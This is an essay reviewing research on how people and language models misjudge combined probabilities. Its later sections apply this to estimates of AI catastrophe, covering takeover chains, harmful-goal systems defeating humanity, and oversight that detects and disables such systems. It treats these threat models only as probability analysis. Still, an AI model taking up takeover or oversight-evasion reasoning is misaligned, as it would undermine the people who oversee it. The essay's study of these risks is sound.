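Estimates from outside the laboratory were scattered in a similar way. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (2023), visitors to a website guessed the risk of exposure at events of different sizes. Exposure is a many-route event because one infected guest is enough. The guesses were 2.5 percentage points too low on average, but individual errors were large. A slight majority guessed too low, and many guessed too high. Visitors also had to guess how common the infection was, so some of these errors probably had nothing to do with combining chances.

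Estimates of pregnancy risk show why it helps to ask people about the component as well as the total. Ela (2017), summarising earlier research, writes that young adults overestimate the chance of pregnancy from one act of unprotected sex and underestimate the chance from repeated acts. Together, the two errors make their beliefs more inconsistent than either error would alone. If someone put the chance at 20% for one act, that would imply about 99% for twenty independent acts. A campaign that corrected only the single-act figure might leave these people feeling safer than before.

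People may also underestimate repeated risks because they prefer to believe that they are safe. Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005), in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk*, propose that motivation contributes to the error alongside mental shortcuts. Tversky and Kahneman had treated wishful thinking as a separate matter. Fischhoff found no sign of it when the stakes were imaginary, but a person who regularly takes a real risk has a stronger reason to play down the danger.

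### Seat belts

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. Slovic and colleagues thought that the small risk of a single trip explained this. From national travel and accident figures they estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in death for the person making it, and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. If trips are independent, the lifetime chances are

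1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01 for death

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33 for a disabling injury

Their explanation does not depend on drivers misjudging these lifetime figures. Every safe trip rewards drivers who skip the belt and mildly punishes those who wear it. People also can't worry about everything, and chances close to zero are obvious ones to ignore. In an earlier experiment with an imaginary farm, the possible losses had the same average cost, and insurance cost the same for each. Only 33% of people insured against a loss with a 0.002 chance, while 73% insured against one with a 0.25 chance. People who ignore each rare loss will be badly prepared for many of them together, even if they could estimate the total risk correctly.

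Slovic and colleagues tested whether people would think differently about seat belts if they saw the risks of driving over a lifetime. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon newspaper. One group read the chances for a single trip, and the other read the chances over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% in the single-trip group. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group.

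The two groups also read opposite advice, which may explain some of the difference between them. The single-trip group read that belts were not necessary because the chances were so small, while the lifetime group read that belts were quite important because the chances were so high. Nobody estimated a lifetime risk before seeing it, so the experiment could not show whether people had underestimated it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later wore a belt, and they doubted that the new attitude would survive more safe trips.

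The lifetime view isn't automatically fairer either, because the effort grows with the number of trips just as the benefit does. A driver who buckles up 40,000 times at five seconds each spends about 56 hours doing it. The comparison between benefit and effort is therefore the same for one trip as for a lifetime. The longer view helps mainly by making the benefit large enough to think about.

### A production line with four steps

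An imaginary whisky factory is the closest these experiments come to a plan or a machine. In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) showed students at Uppsala University a production line with four independent steps. Some students saw the chance of an error at each step and judged the chance of at least one error in the product. Others saw the chance that each step would go right and judged the chance of an error-free product. The first experiment had 40 students. Half of them worked with the same numbers in a story about viruses in the blood instead of the factory.

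Before they had any feedback, the students underestimated the chance of at least one error and overestimated the chance of none, as Tversky and Kahneman would have predicted. Their answers looked more like averages than like partial adjustments. For steps with error chances of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 0.16, while the true chance of at least one error is 0.52.

The students then made 60 judgments and saw the correct answer after each one. Their typical error, over all versions of the task, fell from 0.23 to 0.09. But most of those who judged the chance of "at least one error" did not learn the correct rule. They seem to have learned to add the chances and reduce the total. The four chances above add up to 0.65, and four fifths of that is 0.52, the correct answer in this case. Two students in the virus version stopped adding when they reached about 0.70, apparently because no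 correct answer in training had been higher. Some students appeared to multiply, but only among those who judged the chance that a whisky would be free of errors.

In a second experiment with 40 other students, some lines had only one or two steps that could go wrong. The students' first judgments were biased in the same directions, and 30 judgments with feedback again reduced the bias.

This is good evidence that the bias can appear when people think about a process instead of a game, and that brief practice can reduce it. But the students saw the correct probability after every judgment. A factory manager sees only whether each bottle was faulty, and would need hundreds of bottles from the same line to learn the probability. Someone who plans one bridge a decade gets almost no feedback.

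### Do misjudged chains make projects late?

People often expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do, an error that psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. For example, a planner might give a project a 0.85 chance of finishing on time when the true chance is 0.60. Compound-event bias would produce this error if planners judged the stages well but combined those judgments badly. Other errors would produce it too.

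- The planner may give each of ten stages a chance of 0.95, which is correct and implies 0.60, but then answer 0.85 for the whole. This is compound-event bias.
- The planner may give each of the ten stages a chance of 0.984 when the true figure is 0.95. These estimates do multiply to 0.85, so the mistake lies in the stages.
- The planner may be right that the ten listed stages each have a chance of 0.984, but may have forgotten a permit and a supplier, each with a chance of 0.84. With those two the product falls to 0.60.

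All three planners are equally overconfident and will miss deadlines equally often, so we can't tell from records of late projects which error people make. A researcher would have to ask planners, before the work began, how likely each stage was to succeed if the earlier ones did and how likely the whole plan was to succeed, then compare these estimates with what happened.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper supports the other two explanations. They wrote that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking when its dangers are hard to imagine or do not come to mind. Later experiments with fault trees showed how little people allow for causes missing from a list. They also described an experiment in which subjects judged whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Once they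 had read a personal description of him, even a useless one, both sets of subjects gave practically the same answers. A planner with a detailed plan may likewise ignore how often similar projects ran late, which is close to a common explanation of the planning fallacy. Some forecasts are also deliberately optimistic, because a firm that quotes an honest date may lose the contract.

Finishing a project on time is a conjunctive event only if every stage must be on time. Suppose a project has four successive stages, each independently and equally likely to finish a week early or a week late. The chance that no stage is late is 1/16, or 0.06. But an early stage can offset a late one, so the project finishes on time or early in 11 of the 16 equally likely cases, a chance of 0.69. Multiplying the four chances therefore greatly underestimates the chance that the project finishes on time or early.

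The calculation is different when four teams work in parallel and the next stage can't begin until all of them have finished. If each team independently has an even chance of finishing by Friday, the chance that all four do is 0.06, and early teams can't make up for a late one. Planners who expect the next stage to start on Friday are making the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman described. Compound-event bias would therefore do the most damage in projects with many parallel parts, so researchers should look for it there. The experiments with marbles, spinners and production lines make it plausible that the bias contributes to late projects, but they can't show how much, because none of them measured a real project.

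### Presenting the risk so that people judge it better

The most direct remedy is to tell people the cumulative risk. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making* (2020) argues for doing this in aviation. A pilot must avoid even one encounter with dangerous weather, so the useful figure is the chance that a route meets it at least once, which a display can calculate. Experts who work in the air traffic system know that forecasts are uncertain, but they do not properly account for the uncertainty on their own.

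However, people may not believe a total that someone else has calculated. According to *Narrative visualizations*, they tend to find the accumulated figure for a tiny risk implausible, and so distrust the data. A driver who has made thousands of safe trips may react this way to an accumulated one-in-three chance of a disabling injury. People also leave calculators unused. The COVID-19 website showed the correct risks on a map, but visitors' guesses in its quiz still varied widely.

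Another approach is to lead people through the calculation so that they work out the total themselves. McCloy and colleagues tried this with 37 people in Dublin and three invented risks. In one problem, villagers have a 30% chance each year of catching an eye infection. All participants worked out how many of 1,000 villagers would stay healthy for one, two and three years. Half of them had questions that pointed them to the right group at each step, first all 1,000 villagers, then the 700 still healthy after one year, then the 490 still healthy after two. After three years, 343 villagers would still be healthy and 657 would have been infected at least once.

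People with the pointed questions got 22 of 24 numbers right on average, and the others got 15. The two main mistakes had also appeared in Doyle's studies. Some people subtracted 300 villagers every year, which leaves 100, and others left the number at 700. In a second experiment, 58 students answered questions about people who fall ill for the first time from each portion of a toxic fruit. The pointed questions helped again, though a third of those who used the right method made arithmetic errors. McCloy and colleagues did not test whether people could later solve a problem without the questions, and working through every step on paper is manageable with three steps but not with fifty.

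Changing percentages to counts of people did not help. Participants who read that "30 out of every 100" villagers fall ill averaged 18 correct numbers, and those who read "30%" averaged 19. The comparison was not strong, since the groups were small and everyone had to answer in numbers of people. Knowing which people to count next seems to have mattered instead, just as Nilsson's students did better with their own estimates on the screen.

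If people prefer to add, it may be easier to give them numbers they can add. Juslin and colleagues found that people combined risks correctly with any consistency only when adding was the right operation. Logarithms make it the right operation. A yearly flood risk of 1% leaves a 0.99 chance of no flood, which becomes −ln(0.99), or 0.01005. Fifty years give 50 × 0.01005 = 0.5025, and converting back gives 1 − e^(−0.5025), or 39%. The adding is easy, but most people would need a table or a calculator to convert back.

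Breaking a risk into its sources usually raises its judged probability, but when each source comes with its own small number, the effect can reverse, as Karmarkar and Kupor found in 13 experiments. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) gives the example of a 58% chance of infection from a flea bite. People judge the infection less likely if they also learn that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. The small numbers seem to lower the judgment even though people are told the total. A safety report that lists a plant's many failure routes, each with a tiny chance, may therefore reassure readers more than one that gives only the total.

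## Trained forecasters and language models on combined questions

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public with little practice at forecasting. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come mostly from people who know the product rule, and some forecasts now come from language models, which can reproduce the rule when prompted. Knowing the rule may not prevent the error, since most of Nilsson's students in Basel had taken a statistics course and still overestimated the probability of pairs of draws.

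A forecaster can also be incoherent without showing the compound-event bias. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance has broken the laws of probability, but that is no reason to expect them to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. A test of the bias has to show the direction of the error separately for "and" questions and "or" questions.

### Superforecasters

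In four tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, thousands of people estimated the chances of world events. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into teams and called them *superforecasters*. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether superforecasters also did better on laboratory problems than undergraduates and regular forecasters from the same tournaments.

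One survey gave five problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. In one problem, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Respondents had to find the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. One way to solve this is to calculate the probabilities of two conjunctions. The chance of cancer and a positive test is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the chance of no cancer and a positive test is 0.99 × 0.096 ≈ 0.095. The answer is 0.008 divided by the sum of the two, or about 8%.

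Forty percent of the superforecasters came within a percentage point of the answer, compared with 18% of the regular forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. Superforecasters did better than the other two groups on all five problems, but most of them were still wrong on each of three problems. Those who got a problem wrong were about as far off as the people in the other groups who got it wrong. So superforecasters used the right method more often, but they were no better at guessing when they didn't use it.

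None of the tasks asked for the chance that two events would both happen, or that at least one would. The study is good evidence that superforecasters are more coherent than other people, but only weak evidence about how they judge conjunctive events. They may have an advantage with some disjunctive events, because Mellers and colleagues report that they adjust their estimates to the length of the period. A government can fall in any month of the year, so a forecaster who gives the year a higher chance than a single month is at least adjusting in the right direction.

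A direct test would compare forecasters' estimates for each stage of a chain with their own estimates for the whole chain, across many chains with known outcomes. Superforecasters have estimated the probabilities of the premises in an argument for AI takeover, but that is only one chain, and its outcome is not yet known.

### Adjusting answers until they obey the rules

People who pool forecasts can give more weight to forecasters whose answers are more coherent. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which this made the pooled forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average.

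Another method adjusts the forecaster's answers. Suppose a forecaster gives A a chance of 0.6, B a chance of 0.4, and both together 0.5, which breaks the conjunction rule. The nearest set of numbers by squared distance that obeys the rule leaves A at 0.6 and moves B and "both" to 0.45. This lowers the forecaster's total squared error whatever happens. If only B happens, the total falls from 0.97 to 0.865, and in the other three cases it falls by 0.005. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a proof that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies.

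The guarantee covers only the total, so an individual estimate can get worse. In the example, the adjustment splits the correction equally between B and "both", because the numbers alone don't show which one is wrong. If 0.4 was right for B and 0.5 for "both" was too high, the method makes the estimate for B worse and only partly corrects the one for "both". It would also leave an answer of 0.39 for "both" unchanged, because 0.39 obeys the conjunction rule, even though the correct answer would be 0.24 if the events were independent.

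Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this kind of adjustment for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes using the evidence and reasoning a language model gives with each forecast. Comparing the reasons behind two conflicting forecasts could show which one to change, which a formula that uses only the numbers cannot do.

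### Early tests of language models

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Costello and Watts had applied this sum to people's estimates. The sum is a weak test of the compound-event bias, because an "and" estimate that is too high can cancel out an "or" estimate that is too low.

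Other sums have an extra added term, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). These sums should equal zero, but answers from people and from all four models made them too high, although larger models came closer to zero. A model with the compound-event bias would produce this result, because it would overestimate the "and" term and underestimate the "or" term. A general pull toward the middle of the scale would produce it too. If A and B are independent and have chances of 0.5 and 0.8, the true values of the three terms are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Moving each a sixth of the way toward 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.417 and 0.833, and the sum becomes 0.083. Zhu and Griffiths favour the second kind of explanation, in which the models, like people, combine what they know about an event with a prior expectation.

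Paleka and colleagues tested each rule separately on real forecasting questions. If a model gives two events chances of 0.5 and 0.8, its answer for "and" must lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and its answer for "or" between 0.8 and 1. They also asked for conditional chances, so that they could test the product rule on chains of two and three events. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. These are the failure rates for o1-mini, then one of the strongest reasoning models:

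| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" lies in the possible range | 24% | 23% |
| "A or B" lies in the possible range | 48% | 48% |
| "And" and "or" add up to A plus B | 65% | 57% |
| Product rule, two events | 41% | 66% |
| Product rule, three events | 30% | 54% |

o1-mini broke the rule for "or" about twice as often as the rule for "and", even though both rules allow equally wide ranges. But the scores don't distinguish answers for "or" that were too low from those that were too high, and the same is true of the product rule. The results show that the model was often incoherent, but not whether it overestimated chains.

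Among the models tested, those that followed the product rule more closely also forecast more accurately. For chains of three events, the correlation between inconsistency and forecast error was 0.78 in one set of questions and 0.75 in the other. Failures on "or" questions were almost uncorrelated with forecast error. Stronger models tend to do better on both measures, so these correlations do not show that fixing the inconsistency would improve the forecasts.

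### Current models on "and"

Recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy on simple questions. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule on the English items, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%. However, a model can obey the rule and still overestimate the probability of every chain of events.

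Familiarity with well-known problems may also inflate the models' scores. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model named Jev on two versions of the Linda problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have some occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original version and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version. Reversing the order of the answers never changed its choice. Many articles and textbooks discuss the Linda problem, so the model may have learned the answer to the original rather than the rule behind it.

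The most informative test of the direction of the error is in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026). Some of its items are claims that are true only if each of two to five smaller claims is true. One item combines three claims: a publisher has its office in a certain building, it publishes a certain author, and that author writes about certain subjects. All the names are invented, so a model can't answer from memory and must rely on reports from sources of varying reliability.

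In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the whole claim is true, the chance that the middle part is true, and the chance that the whole claim is true if the middle part is true and if it is false. For the publisher, the correct chances are 0.458 for the whole claim, 0.487 for the middle part, and 0.939 for the whole claim given the middle part. Because the whole claim is false if the middle part is false, its chance equals the product of the last two numbers, which is 0.457 and matches 0.458 up to rounding. A model's direct answer for the whole claim is too high relative to its other estimates if it exceeds the product of its estimates for the middle part and for the whole claim given the middle part.

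Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, answering 0.55 instead of 0.50 is a gap of 0.20. The table gives the results for all items that depend on a hidden fact, including some that are not chains:

| Model | Average size of the gap | Average gap with its sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 |
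| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 |

A plus sign means that the direct answer was higher than the model's other estimates imply. The two most coherent models have almost no average gap, and their typical gaps are under two percentage points. On the chain items alone, Haiku's gap was +0.22 when the question stated every probability, and DeepSeek's was +0.19 when the question used only words such as "usually". Gemini's was −0.32 on the items described in words. Haiku and DeepSeek therefore leaned in the direction of the human error and Gemini leaned the other way, by roughly five to eight percentage points near the middle of the scale.

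Even the positive gaps are doubtful evidence for the bias. When a model's two routes disagreed strongly, the answer built from the parts was closer to the truth only 28% of the time for Haiku and 38% for DeepSeek, so lowering these models' estimates for the whole to match their parts would usually have made them worse. For Gemini, the answer built from the parts was closer 64% of the time. These three figures also cover items that are not chains.

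The test used only 40 chain claims, and some comparisons split a claim by a source's reliability instead of by one of the claim's parts. Potash also left out claims with a true chance below 0.1, whereas people make their largest errors, measured as ratios, on unlikely chains. The models' gaps varied from item to item much more than they shifted in a common direction, so a single correction factor would not remove them.

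### Asking about each event separately

Most of these tests put each question to the model in a new conversation, as different users would, which matters a great deal for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns and calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against each model's answers. This profit equals the largest change to any single answer needed to reach the nearest coherent set of answers. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, or changes of 0.2 and about 20 percentage points.

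GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that combined two stocks, or several days for one stock. When they asked all 14 questions about a single day at once, its incoherence fell close to zero. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence.

Irrelevant remarks also made the model's answers less coherent. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had an effect. This resembles anchoring in people, but the measure covers only how well the answers fitted together, so they may not have moved toward 70%.

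Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that models give more consistent probabilities when they answer related questions in one conversation. They tested whether the chances of all outcomes add up to 1, whether a broader event gets at least as high a chance as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event get the same chance. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios in nearly every test. Within one conversation, Gemini broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports very good scores for most models on two similar rules. Training may also help, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews experiments in which it made models' probabilities more coherent. None of this evidence concerns the compound-event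 bias specifically, and a model could make its answers consistent by changing a good estimate to fit a bad one.

There is much less evidence on the direction of errors for "or" questions than for "and" questions. Andrews and Sarkar give one especially incoherent example. The model assigned probabilities of 0.40 and 0.383 to two ranges of returns that don't overlap, and 0.817 to the range that combines them. The first two add up to 0.783, so the model's answer for "either" was too high, the opposite of the human error. One example chosen for its incoherence can't show a general tendency, and none of these tests reports an average direction for "or".

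The tests also provide little evidence about long chains of events. Andrews and Sarkar included patterns over four days, and Potash's claims had up to five parts, but neither study reports how the error changes with the number of events. None of the tests required a model to estimate a chain of seven or ten stages, which is a serious gap for anyone using these models to estimate risk.

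## Which way the error would push an estimate of AI catastrophe

None of the experiments with marbles, spinners, production lines or forecasting questions tested estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, so any claim about how compound-event bias affects those estimates is an inference. The evidence is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size, and the direction depends on how a person has divided the catastrophe into smaller events.

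### Chains of steps and lists of routes

Suppose someone believes that six things must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe, such as a company building a very capable system, the system having harmful goals, and people failing to notice in time. If the person gives each step a 0.8 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 0.26. Anyone who estimates the overall chance by intuition will probably answer too high, because people's answers tend to stay close to the chance of a single step.

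Another person thinks that any one of seven independent events, such as an engineered plague or a takeover by a hostile system, would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and gives each a chance of 0.1. The chance of at least one is 0.52, as in the seven-draw marble bet. If this person estimates that chance by intuition, the answer will probably be too low.

The size of the error depends on its cause. The table applies three of the explanations that psychologists have proposed, assuming that people who anchor cover half the distance to the correct answer and that people who misread their memories do so 10% of the time:

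| How the catastrophe could happen | Correct | Anchoring | Averaging | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six required steps at 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Seven separate routes at 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Seven separate routes at 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Anchoring and averaging both lead people to overestimate the probability of the chain and underestimate the probability of the lists. Misreading memories instead raises the estimate for a list of very unlikely routes. That explanation fits AI catastrophe poorly, since nobody has memories of one to misread. Still, the prediction that people underestimate lists is less certain when each route is very unlikely.

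### Rewording the question and dividing it differently

Asking about safety instead of catastrophe doesn't change the prediction. If catastrophe needs all six steps, safety needs only one of them to fail, so the chain to catastrophe is also a list of six routes to safety. Each route has a chance of 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 0.74. A person who starts from 0.2 and adjusts halfway to 0.74 answers 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for catastrophe, the same overestimate as before. Likewise, safety requires that all seven routes to catastrophe fail, so asking about safety gives the same underestimate of catastrophe.

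The direction of the error can depend on how a forecaster divides the catastrophe into parts. Suppose its true chance is 0.30. One forecaster sees it as six steps, each with a chance of 0.82 given the earlier ones. Another sees it as seven independent routes, each with a chance of 0.05. Calculated correctly, both descriptions give about 0.30. But if both forecasters judge by feel and land halfway between the chance of a single part and the correct answer, the first estimates 0.56 and the second 0.18. Their estimates would differ by a factor of three even though neither had made a mistake about any of the parts.

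Many real dangers are both conjunctive and disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third one does. The two errors can then cancel out, as they did with Fischhoff's twelve sets of spinners. Suppose there are seven independent routes to catastrophe, each a chain of three steps with a probability of 0.5 per step. The correct probability of catastrophe is 0.61. Someone who adjusts only halfway from the probability of one step to that of the whole chain puts each chain at 0.31 instead of 0.125. If they also adjust only halfway from the probability of one route to that of all seven combined, they arrive at 0.62. A reasonable overall estimate is therefore weak evidence that a person has combined the parts well.

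### When the parts are linked

In the six-step example, each 0.8 was the chance of a step given that the earlier steps had happened, so multiplying them to get 0.26 was correct even if the steps were linked. But people often estimate each step separately, and multiplying those estimates can give an answer that is far off. If the six steps always happen together or not at all, the chance of all six is 0.8. Similarly, the chance of at least one of the seven routes is 0.1 if they always occur together.

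Links between AI risks could easily be strong. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that governments and companies are careless, the seven routes are dangerous only if they are, and each route then has an independent 0.5 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each route alone still has a 0.1 chance of causing one, but the chance that at least one does is 0.20, not the 0.52 it would be if the routes were fully independent.

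The steps in a chain can also be linked. For example, AI progress might have a 0.75 chance of being fast, and each of the six steps might have a 0.95 chance if progress is fast and a 0.35 chance if it is slow. Each step alone then still has a chance of 0.8, but the chance of all six is 0.55. A biased forecaster who treated the steps as independent, and adjusted only halfway from 0.8 to the correct 0.26, would give a similar answer of 0.53. The answer alone therefore wouldn't show whether the forecaster was biased or had sensibly allowed for the link.

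Links of this kind move the correct answer toward the probability of a single part, and the bias moves people's estimates in the same direction. Some links work the other way. For instance, an early accident might frighten governments into banning dangerous research, which would make the later steps less likely.

### Reassurances with many parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, applied these findings to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He used Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, seven events at 90% and seven at 10%. He described extinction in the next century as disjunctive because it could come from any of the dangers discussed in other chapters of the same book, or from one that nobody foresaw. He added that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy, which gives futurists a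 reason to tell one story instead.

If extinction could happen in many ways, we would expect people who judge its probability by feel to underestimate the total risk from all causes. AI is only one of those causes, so a person could underestimate the total and still estimate the risk from AI correctly, or even overestimate it.

Yudkowsky also warned about detailed reassurances. His example is a claim that nobody need worry about war with nanotechnology (machines built at the molecular scale) because a United Nations commission will develop it first, prevent its spread until a defence exists, and keep a defence that stops every accidental or malicious outbreak indefinitely. If safety needs all of these things, it is a conjunctive event. With four conditions at 0.9 each, the chance of safety is 0.66. Someone who adjusts only halfway from 0.9 to 0.66 would say 0.78, and so put the danger at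 0.22 instead of 0.34.

A vivid account of a catastrophe can have the opposite effect and make it seem too likely. Yudkowsky recounts a test that Tversky and Kahneman gave to professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension, and gave significantly higher answers. A detailed story of an AI takeover could seem too likely for the same reason, though stories can also overstate the protection against one.

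### Many things that must go right

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, has a more than 90% chance of leading to ruin within our lifetimes. He described survival as a narrow target because many things have to go right. Acquaintances had assumed he saw ruin as the narrow target, one that humanity would have to work to hit.

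He listed more than a dozen of them in three groups. The state of the world must leave at least one leading organisation enough time to build AGI safely. Researchers must solve the technical problem of making AGI do what its developers intend, and must foresee every lethal difficulty early enough. The organisation must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure, and must not leak the technology.

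If survival needs all of these conditions, it is a conjunctive event and ruin is a disjunctive one. Fifteen independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, would all hold only 21% of the time, so the chance of ruin would be 79%. Someone who started at 90% and adjusted only halfway to 21% when estimating survival would put the chance of ruin at about 45%. Compound-event bias would therefore lead people who accept Soares's picture to underestimate the chance of ruin. Soares does not appeal to the bias himself, and this prediction is an inference from the experiments.

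However, Soares acknowledges that the conditions are linked. He had warned others against the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for getting too low a probability by splitting a claim into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. He considered whether he was making the mirror-image mistake, and answered that a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival exceeds the product of the separate chances. Adding conditions cannot reduce it below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

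Suppose survival requires fifteen conditions, and there is a 10% chance that humanity handles AGI very well, in which case each condition has a chance of 0.99. Otherwise each has a chance of 0.7. The chance of survival is then about 9%. Each condition has an overall chance of 0.73, and multiplying fifteen of those as if they were independent gives 0.9%, about a tenth of the right figure. Twenty more conditions would lower the true chance only to about 7%. Under these assumptions, a high estimate of ruin depends mostly on how unlikely humanity is to handle AGI very well, and hardly at all on the number of conditions. Soares's reasons for pessimism about humanity's competence include the US government's handling of COVID-19, which he took as a sign that a warning doesn't reliably produce a sensible response.

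Survival may also not require everything on the list. Soares grants that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or poor coordination between countries. In the comments under his post, the user titotal objected that the argument leaves out a step, since a system with harmful goals must also be able to defeat humanity, and thought it wrong to treat that as nearly certain without saying so. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the near certainty. He argued that human brains did not evolve to do science, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about the game of Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

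If titotal is right, ruin requires that something go wrong and that the AI then win. With a 0.91 chance of the first and a 0.5 chance of the second, the chance of ruin is 0.46. People judging by feel might underestimate the chance that something goes wrong but overestimate the chance that both happen, so the direction of the overall error is no longer clear.

### Four layers of safety

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, started from survival and reached a structure opposite to Soares's. They described four ways for humanity to come through:

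- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which they call a technical plateau.
- Humanity bans the research, which they call a cultural plateau.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity (oversight).

Any one of the four stories is enough for humanity to survive, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper defines destruction to include extinction, a drastic fall in population and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. It compares the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

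Destruction is therefore a chain of four failures, and people who judge it by feel should rate it too likely. The table compares the correct answer with the answer of someone who goes halfway, for three of the cases that Cappelen and colleagues consider:

| Chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones did | Chance that all four fail | Answer from going halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
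| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The halfway answers are only an illustration, but the one for 0.5 resembles the answers subjects gave for three events with a probability of 0.5 each. A strong optimist who gave each layer a 90% chance of holding, but combined the layers by intuition, could arrive at a 5% risk of catastrophe, which is 500 times too high. Cappelen and colleagues use 5% as an example of a significant risk.

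However, they multiplied the probabilities on paper instead of combining them by feel, starting with the chance that the first layer fails, then the chance that the next fails if the first has, and so on. This keeps compound-event bias out of the combination, so any remaining error must come from the arithmetic or from the probabilities given to the parts.

For a pessimist who gives each of the four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, the paper puts the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power, and 24% is the result for five layers. This arithmetic error is small compared with the effect of changing the probabilities assigned to each layer. If each layer's chance of failing is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of destruction about doubles, from 6% to 13%.

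### Errors that remain in the parts

A forecaster can easily misjudge a layer's chance of success by forgetting that the earlier layers have already failed. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, worked through an example in which each layer starts with a 50% chance of success, which gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. Using one AI to oversee another works only if the overseer is aligned. If half the promise of oversight rests on such methods, its chance of success falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. That is an increase of half, though Grossi calls it about a third. If a further method of oversight depends on a research ban, the chance of destruction becomes 10.4%.

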